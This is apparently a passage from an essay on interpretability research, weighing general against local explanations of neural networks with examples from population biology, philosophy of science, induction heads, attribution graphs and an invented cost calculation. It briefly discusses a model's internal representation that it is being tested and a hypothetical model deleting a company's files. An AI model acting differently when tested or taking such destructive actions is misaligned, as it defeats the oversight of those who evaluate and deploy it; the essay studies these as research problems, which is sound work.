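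That reading would be a reason to investigate, but would not show that the concept affected the response. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, the researchers had to steer the model to get evidence of an effect, and steering introduced its own uncertainties. As a simpler improvement, the post on CHIVE recommends that future investigations report what a reader could see in the transcript separately from what only the tool revealed.

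## Can an explanation be both general and useful?

Many of the successful predictions and repairs so far concern one narrow behaviour in one model, such as choosing between "Mary" and "John" or making a verb agree with its subject. A company whose model answers millions of requests would prefer explanations that cover more. But researchers often broaden an explanation by leaving out details, which may be the ones needed to predict or change a particular response.

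### Inputs, behaviours and models

"General" can mean that an explanation covers many inputs, many behaviours or many models. The rotation formula for addition modulo 113 covers every possible input, but only one behaviour of one small network. The toxic persona that OpenAI's researchers found in GPT-4o helps explain many behaviours, since it affects answers on unrelated subjects. A claim like "language models tend to favour items at the start of a list" might be roughly true of many models but still predict each one poorly.

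The kind of generality that matters depends on the job. The engineers at the laptop shop have one model, so they want an explanation of its bias that still holds for longer lists and other products. A regulator, or a researcher preparing for models that don't exist yet, has more reason to look for mechanisms that many models share.

### What ecologists give up

The best-known argument that a scientific model can't have every desirable quality at once comes from ecology. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, imagined a completely faithful model of many species that evolve and affect one another in a changing environment. It might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, many of them taking a lifetime each. The computers of the time couldn't solve such equations, and even a solution would be too complicated for a biologist to interpret.

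Biologists therefore simplify their models. They want a model to apply to many systems (generality), reflect what really happens in them (realism) and give exact predictions (precision). Levins argued that no manageable model can maximise all three, and described three strategies that each sacrifice one. Researchers who study neural networks make comparable choices.

| Sacrificed | In population biology | A comparable choice with neural networks |
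|---|---|---|
| Generality | Fishery biologists measure what matters for one population and predict its numbers in the short term | Tracing a circuit for one task in one model |
| Realism | Physicists write exact equations for predators and prey that ignore time lags, much as others ignore friction | Calculating how a network would learn if its layers were infinitely wide |
| Precision | Levins predicts only the direction of an effect, such as that uncertain environments lead species to use a wider range of conditions | Predicting that a model will favour early items in a list, but not how often |

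Levins preferred to sacrifice precision, but he acknowledged that general models leave out factors that have small effects, or that have large effects only in rare cases. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect many of the dangers from AI to come from rare cases, so models this general may not be suitable for safety engineering.

General models also group different causes together. In Levins's example, a varying climate, a patchy habitat and scarce food can all affect a species by making its environment less certain. A biologist who knows only that the environment is uncertain can predict some of the consequences but can't tell which of these conditions caused the uncertainty. The same could be true of a neural network's internal representation that it is being tested. If many cues in a prompt feed into that one representation, engineers can steer against it without knowing the cues. But to write a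 more convincing test, they would have to find out which cues in the old one activated the representation.

Levins called the conflicts between these aims "irreconcilable". He proposed building several models with different simplifications and trusting the results they share, because those results probably don't depend on any one false assumption. *Forty years of 'the strategy'* interprets this defence of many idealised models as the core of his article.

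### Depth without breadth

The philosophers Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) argue in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* that an explanation is deeper when it holds under more changes to the system it explains, not simply when it applies to more systems. They imagine two neural circuits, one found in animals as different as snails and humans and the other in a single species of snail. If the laws that describe the two circuits hold under the same interventions, the explanation of the widespread circuit is no deeper than that of the other.

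They start with a shallow explanation of how tall a plant grows:

$$Y = a_1 X_1 + a_2 X_2 + U$$

Here $Y$ is the height, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the amounts of water and fertiliser, and $U$ stands for unknown influences. A gardener can use the equation to estimate what more water would do. The equation fails if the gardener gives the plant much of the season's water on the last day. A theory of how plants grow should still hold in that case, so it would be a deeper explanation.

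Galileo's law of falling bodies is another example. Near the Earth's surface, an object falls a distance $h = 4.9\,t^2$ metres in $t$ seconds. From Newton's laws, one can derive a version that includes the mass $M$ and radius $R$ of the planet, with $G$ as the gravitational constant:

$$h = \frac{GM}{2R^2}\,t^2$$

This gives Galileo's 4.9 with the Earth's mass and radius, and about 1.9 with those of Mars. Newton's version is deeper because it shows what 4.9 depends on. A statement that combined Galileo's law with a law about gases would also cover more, but it wouldn't improve anyone's understanding of falling. Similarly, a catalogue of a thousand unrelated circuits covers many behaviours without explaining any of them more deeply.

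This kind of generality tends to make an explanation more useful. An explanation that holds under more interventions lets people answer more questions about what would happen if things were different, and so gives them more control (Imbert, 2013). The explanation that certain attention heads track depth lacked this generality, because the heads did so in familiar bracket sequences but changed roles on new ones. Finding similar heads in a hundred other networks would not have made the explanation hold for new sequences.

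A deeper explanation can still be less accurate. Hitchcock and Woodward point out that a simple rule based on direct observation is often more accurate within its own domain than a deeper theory, especially in biology and the social sciences. The laptop shop's counts may predict the average share of first-place picks better than the circuit does, because the counts reflect many small influences that the circuit leaves out. Explanations also differ in how easily people can reason with them and how well they fit with other knowledge. Adding the backup heads to the circuit for finishing a sentence made the explanation more complete but harder to remember.

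If explanations were judged only by how many interventions they hold under, the most detailed one might always be the best. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argues that the 2003 account seems to imply that high-level explanations are never superior to detailed ones. By that standard, a complete list of a network's weights would be a better explanation than any circuit. Saatsi (2022), in *Explanatory Power*, distinguishes how an explanation relates to the world from how it relates to the people who use it. The list of weights does very well in the first respect, but nobody could use it to understand why the network refused a request.

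Sometimes an explanation can also drop detail without losing accuracy about interventions. This is possible when an algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, a condition that Geiger and colleagues write as an equation. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ the algorithm and $\omega(i)$ the intervention on the algorithm that corresponds to an intervention $i$ on the network, then

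$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

where $\tau$ translates the network's state into the algorithm's variables. Changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as changing the algorithm and running that. Someone who asks only about the algorithm's variables then loses nothing by ignoring the rest of the network. The translation has to be reasonably simple, since an unrestricted one can match almost any algorithm to any network.

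### Explanations made for their users

In *Idealization and Many Aims*, the philosopher Potochnik gives another reason to expect many explanations of the same thing. Scientists often understand something better by deliberately misrepresenting causes that don't matter to their immediate interests, and different scientists have different interests. She therefore expects scientists to keep representing any phenomenon in a variety of ways, each suited to a very specific aim. A review of her 2017 book, *Idealization and the Aims of Science*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists prediction, education and informing policy among the aims that often conflict.

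Williams and colleagues apply a similar idea to neural networks. Researchers who train larger SAEs often find that one feature splits into several more specific ones, and many see this as a sign that they haven't yet found the true features. Williams and colleagues question whether there is a single true set. They would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps people understand, predict and change the network for a given purpose. For example, a company that only wants to send programming questions to a specialised model may need just one feature for computer code. An engineer looking for the cause of a security flaw may need separate features for things such as passwords and file permissions.

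The aim determines which details matter, but whether an explanation gets those details right depends on the network, so an explanation isn't good just because someone likes it. Thompson makes the related point in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* that a true explanation would remain true even if no person could understand it.

*Big Dragons on Small Islands*, a reply to Potochnik, argues that she underestimates highly particular explanations, which describe what happened in a single case. People who investigate AI incidents often want this kind of explanation. If a model deletes a company's files, the company wants to know why it happened that day, and a pattern common to most models may not be enough to explain that.

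### Is the conflict unavoidable?

Levins softened his position, or at least clarified it, 27 years later. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober had argued that some changes make a model more general, realistic and precise all at once. In *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993), Levins agreed that this can happen, and said he had claimed only that nobody can maximise all three together. A poor model can improve in every respect, but as it gets better, the joint improvements become smaller, until any gain in one respect means a loss in another.

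Interpretability researchers may often be far from that frontier, in which case the conflict Levins described is not what limits them. For example, replacing a feature's wrong label with a better one can make predictions about the feature both more accurate and more widely applicable.

More detail can also make a model less realistic. Levins gives the example of a model in which plants need "nutrients". Replacing that word with "zinc and magnesium" adds detail but wrongly suggests that nitrogen and phosphorus are less important. An account of a refusal that names two attention heads and omits ten others that matter as much could mislead an engineer in the same way. "The model recognised the request as harmful" would be vaguer but less misleading.

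Philosophers disagree about whether the conflict can be avoided. Levins thinks it is unavoidable at the frontier, at least in population biology, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who disagrees. Hitchcock and Woodward claim only that depth and accuracy sometimes compete. Potochnik's view implies that no single explanation will serve everyone, because people's aims differ, but someone with one clear aim might not have to give up much. *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building* examines three case studies of a related trade-off and concludes that it isn't a strict theoretical limit and that the best way to handle it depends heavily on context.

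Levins blamed the conflict partly on nature and partly on "a mind that can only cope with few variables at a time". His argument is weaker for neural networks than for fish because researchers can measure every activation, and a computer can track far more variables than a person can. The part of the conflict that comes from human limits should therefore shrink when a computer can use the explanation in a person's place.

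### A mechanism that many models share

Induction heads, which researchers have found in many language models, are a good example of generality across models. Suppose a text mentions "Ms Okafor" and later contains "Ms" again. An attention head in an early layer has marked each word with the word before it, so "Okafor" carries the mark "Ms". At the second "Ms", an induction head attends to "Okafor" because of that mark and raises its probability as the next word. Because the mechanism doesn't depend on the particular words, it works for names, phrases and lines of code that did not appear in the model's training data.

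An engineer can use this knowledge to make a few rough predictions, such as that a model will probably continue a pattern that the prompt repeats. But it is of little help with most requests. If a customer asks which of four laptops is best for video editing, the answer may depend on the model's knowledge of processors, its bias towards the top of the list and many other influences. Induction heads are one of these influences, and the general account doesn't include the size of their effect.

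Thompson distinguishes asking why something happens in a particular case from asking why it happens in general. Her example is a class of neurons that differ greatly in their molecular details but respond to electrical current in the same way. Neuroscientists explain the similarity by showing that a single mathematical model describes all of these neurons. The explanation works because it leaves out the differences between them, which is also why it can't replace a detailed account of one cell.

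Induction heads have been useful mainly to people who want to know how language models work in general, such as the designers of new kinds of language model whom Potts mentions. A designer can benefit from knowing what most models do, even without being able to predict a particular answer. Simon and colleagues also list induction heads among the discoveries that have prompted theoretical work on how networks learn.

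### An explanation of one response

An attribution graph explains a single response. Anthropic's researchers build one by finding the features that were active while the model processed a prompt and drawing an arrow from one feature to another wherever the first contributed to the second. A researcher can follow the arrows backwards from the output to see which features contributed to it and through which intermediate steps. The researcher can also use the graph to choose interventions, such as suppressing an intermediate feature to see whether the answer changes.

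The graph's features come from a trained dictionary, so the graph omits whatever the dictionary fails to capture. It also omits features that would have become active only if the user had worded the request differently. An engineer can therefore use the graph to guess what suppressing a feature would do, but it is a poor basis for guessing how the model would respond to another prompt.

The other limit is the time each explanation takes. Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to explain a short prompt. At three hours each, explaining 10,000 such prompts would take 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work. Spending hours on a prompt may be reasonable after a serious incident but not for ordinary requests.

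Researchers can also use many local explanations to find a general one. Suppose the laptop engineers made graphs for 50 recommendations and found the same path from "follows a colon" to the final answer in 40 of them. They would have reason to think they had found a common mechanism, and the ten exceptions would suggest where it stops applying. Levins thought that understanding comes from relating the general to the particular in this way, not from generality alone.

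### Ninety extra predictions or eighty

A simple calculation shows how a broad explanation and a narrow one can be almost equally useful. The example and its figures are invented. A team has to predict how a model will respond to 10,000 requests, and it can use either of two explanations. The general account applies to 90% of the requests and makes predictions about them one percentage point more accurate. The local account applies to only 2% but adds 40 points. The number of extra correct predictions is

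$$\text{requests} \times \text{share covered} \times \text{gain in accuracy}$$

This gives 10,000 × 0.90 × 0.01 = 90 for the general account and 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.40 = 80 for the local one. The general account's total is slightly higher, but its advantage disappears once we count the time needed to use it. Suppose a person needs one minute to apply either account to a request.

| | General account | Local account |
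|---|---|---|
| Requests covered | 9,000 | 200 |
| Extra correct predictions | 90 | 80 |
| Time spent applying it | 150 hours | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Time per extra correct prediction | 100 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

The local account is now 40 times as efficient. If the team first had to spend 40 hours working it out, while the general account was already in a textbook, the local account would take 32.5 minutes per extra correct prediction, still much less than the general account's 100. But if software could apply both accounts in almost no time, the general one would be better, because it gives ten more correct predictions and needs no research.

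The stakes can matter more than the cost. If the 200 requests are about doses of medicine and the rest are about film recommendations, the team should probably choose the local account. If the two accounts cost the same, the local one is the better choice when its correct predictions are worth more than 1.125 times as much as the others (90 / 80). Low stakes could instead favor the general account, for example if the local one covers only requests for limericks.

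An account can also be general across models. If the general account works equally well for five models that each receive 10,000 requests, it gives 450 extra correct predictions. The local account still gives 80, unless the team repeats the research for each of the other models. A company that releases a new model every few months therefore has good reason to look for shared mechanisms, even if each one helps only a little.

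The team also has to know where the local explanation stops applying. If people mistakenly use it on another 1,000 requests and their accuracy on those drops by 8 percentage points, they lose 80 correct predictions, which cancels the whole benefit. Explanations that fail out of distribution are therefore much less useful than their results on familiar inputs suggest.

A small gain is also hard to confirm. Suppose the team compares 9,000 predictions made with the general account to 9,000 made without it, on different requests, and about 70% of them are correct. Chance alone would often produce a difference of 0.7 points, so an observed gain of one point would be weak evidence that the account helps. A gain of 40 points would be obvious even with 200 predictions in each group.

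If the team has the resources for both accounts, and the general one covers all 200 of the local one's requests, the team can use the local account on those 200 and the general account on the remaining 8,800. This would give 80 + 88 = 168 extra correct predictions.

### A general theory with the details filled in

Newton's laws suggest that a general explanation can be precise about particular cases. They apply to every planet, and they give an exact prediction for Mars once someone supplies its mass and radius. A general theory of neural networks might work the same way.

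Ayonrinde and Jaburi have a measure that helps to show how. They distinguish how well an explanation $E$ accounts for each observation separately from how well it connects several observations, which they call co-explanation:

$$\log \frac{P(x_1, \ldots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}$$

Suppose a model always picks the item in the same position from lists of four, but nobody knows which position. This general rule doesn't help anyone predict the first choice, because the chance that the model picks the top item is still 1/4. But the rule does connect the choices, because the chance that the model picks the top item from two lists is also 1/4, compared with 1/16 if the choices were unrelated. Anyone who knows the rule and has seen one choice can predict all the later ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think interpretability researchers have neglected explanations that unify observations or derive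 universal principles.

A real example comes from training. The learning rate determines how far each step of training changes a network's weights, and finding the best value by trial and error on a large model is expensive. With the usual settings, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider. Theorists worked out how to separate the effect of width:

$$\eta = \eta_0 \cdot \text{width}^{\,c}$$

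Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\eta_0$ is a number that doesn't depend on the network's size, and the theory gives the exponent $c$. If $c$ were −1, a network 16 times as wide would need a learning rate one sixteenth as large. Engineers can find a good $\eta_0$ on a small network and use it for a large one. Simon and colleagues describe an experiment on transformers in which the best setting stayed nearly constant across widths once the researchers scaled it properly. The theory strictly concerns networks of unlimited width and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well on real ones. Still, the theory is general, and engineers can use it to make a specific and valuable choice.

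This refutes the strongest version of the claim that generality and usefulness conflict, but it doesn't show that a similar theory could predict what a model will say. Simon and colleagues accept that laws about coarse statistics are too low-level to answer questions about meaning on their own. Even for coarse statistics, nobody can yet reliably calculate from first principles how quickly a model's performance will improve with its size.

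The details may also be the hardest part. Newton's theory needs two numbers for Mars, whereas a model's decision to recommend a particular laptop may depend on billions of weights and everything in the prompt. Simon and colleagues hope that different networks learn similar internal representations because they learn from similar data, in which case a theory would need fewer details about each network. They report growing evidence of this, but add that the result depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

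Huang and colleagues predicted wrong answers using counterfactual simulation, a modest example of adding local detail to a general explanation. The general explanation is a proposed mechanism for a whole task, such as naming the country a city is in. The local detail is the network's activation on a new prompt, which a computer can read and test automatically.

### If local explanations become cheap

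AI systems could also help by producing local explanations much more cheaply, as Goodfire's agents and CHIVE have begun to do. CHIVE's investigations cost one or two dollars each, so 10,000 would cost $10,000 to $20,000. These explanations differ from attribution graphs, since CHIVE's are relational and a description of one neuron doesn't describe a circuit. But they suggest that the hours of human work each explanation takes won't always limit how many can be produced.

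How much this would matter depends on how behaviours are distributed. In the invented example, 45 local accounts that each covered a different 2% of requests would together cover 90% of them. If each account raised accuracy on its requests by 40 percentage points, the team would gain 45 × 80 = 3,600 correct predictions, compared with 90 from the general account. That catalogue of unrelated explanations would be very useful, even though Hitchcock and Woodward would not call it deep. But researchers may find the easiest and most common patterns first. If each new account covered half as many requests as the one before, an endless series would cover fewer than 400 requests and add fewer than 160 correct predictions. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth for a large language model.

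Explanations that are easy to produce also have to be correct, and checking them may take more work than producing them. Many of CHIVE's written explanations are probably partly wrong. A person can't check 10,000 explanations carefully, so developers would need automatic tests, such as checking whether each explanation predicts the result of an experiment the AI system hasn't yet run.

Thousands of local results can also be combined into something general. Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's experiments as training data to produce a general predictor of the effects of prompt edits, but not a general explanation that people could read. Developers could use the predictor to anticipate many changes in behaviour, but they would need further tests to find out when its predictions stop being accurate.
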